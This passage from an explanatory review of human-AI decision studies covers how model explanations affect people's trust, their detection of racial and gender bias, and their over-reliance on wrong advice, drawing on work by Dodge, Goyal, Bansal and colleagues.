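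Participants who saw the most information followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%), and they reported more trust in it than those who saw the least. Of four fairness ratings, only the one about race differed significantly between the groups. It averaged 3.9 out of 7 among people with the least information and 4.8 in each of the other groups. Twelve of the 28 people with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but no participant in any group worked out the rule.

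The additional trust was unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because all the participants judged the same model and its quality can't have caused the difference between them. But the experiment was small, and it did not include a faithful explanation for comparison, such as a sentence stating the rule, which would presumably have destroyed most people's trust. The display was also designed to hide the bias. It showed similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which would have made it easier to see that the model predicted failure for all the Black men. The results are therefore evidence against judging an explanation by how much it contains, not against explanations in general. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that misleading explanations can raise even legal experts' trust in a discriminatory bail model.

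### Whether explanations help people notice bias

Faithful explanations can expose unfairness, but the type of explanation matters, and so do the views of the person reading it. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about reoffending. The predictions came from simple models that the researchers had trained on the Broward County data, either in its original form or after adjusting it to reduce racial bias. Each participant judged six defendants, with one of four kinds of explanation:

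- how strongly each feature counted in the model, as a row of plus or minus signs
- how often people in each category, such as an age group, had the predicted outcome
- which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction
- how many past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome.

For some defendants, changing only their race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than others, and the gap in ratings was wider when the explanation was about the individual defendant than when it described the model or its data as a whole. The list of changes was unsurprisingly the most effective explanation, because it could show directly that a Black defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white.

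Even this explanation lowered the fairness ratings only of people who already thought it unfair to use race. A third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral factor, and they rated the biased model no less fair than the adjusted one. The result was statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for these prior views, so it needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because people who learn from an explanation that race changed a prediction must still decide whether to object. Among people who already trusted machine learning, explanations of how the whole model worked made its predictions seem even fairer.

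Noticing unfairness doesn't always lead people to make fairer decisions. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict which loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. Among the applicants they saw, the model predicted timely repayment for three out of five men but only two out of five women. One version of the model used gender directly. Another used the applicant's university and marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant.

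Participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart listed gender, but not significantly more likely when it listed the university. Yet in both versions, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the model's decisions. The charts also made participants more accurate, but the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so anyone who copied the model's bias would tend to score better.

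Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women at about two-thirds of the rate for men. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges women mostly attended. Participants without charts didn't make fairer decisions, even when the information convinced them that the model was unfair. In the university version, those who had both the charts and the warnings recognised the bias more often and approved more women. They knew from the warnings what to look for, and the charts presumably helped them see which applicants the bias had affected. In the gender version, people with charts also approved more women after the warning, but the gap between men and women didn't narrow significantly.

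This result favours using explanations together with an audit. Someone first has to measure approval rates by group and identify which features act as proxies, and neither step requires a chart of the model's reasoning. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people continued to make less fair decisions after losing access to the model and its explanations, so a late warning may not make people's decisions fair again.

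### Following advice that is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which people did better with help from an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In almost all of them, the AI would have done better still by itself. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, while the AI managed 87%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise their accuracy, so these studies can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

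Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the logic questions.

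On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when people saw the AI's confidence figure and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations brought no significant improvement over the confidence figure on any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, so people over-relied on the AI when it was wrong.

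The gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose an AI is right in 84% of cases, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by 2 percentage points in those cases but lowers it by 10 points in the rest. The overall change is 0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = 0.08 points. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that the explanation did nothing, even though it made people considerably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

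The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed obvious mistakes and learned to be wary.

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that argued for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, this made people less inclined to follow the AI in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate. Doubting the AI helps only if a person can then find the right answer. Participants rated explanations by human experts as more useful than the AI's own, but didn't make better decisions with them. A company that asks users whether they like its explanations will therefore learn little about whether those explanations improve decisions.

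These were short tasks for paid volunteers, and doctors or judges might use explanations more carefully. They might also benefit from explanations that are easier to check. Highlighting the positive words in a review doesn't help a reader who misses the negative ending, but a doctor warned that a new drug interacts with one the patient already takes can check a specific line in the patient's record.

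The confidence figure did as well as any of the explanations, although it did not explain how the AI reached its answer. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted the figure using cases with known answers, so that it would better reflect how often the AI was right. People who relied on it were therefore trusting how the AI had performed on those cases.
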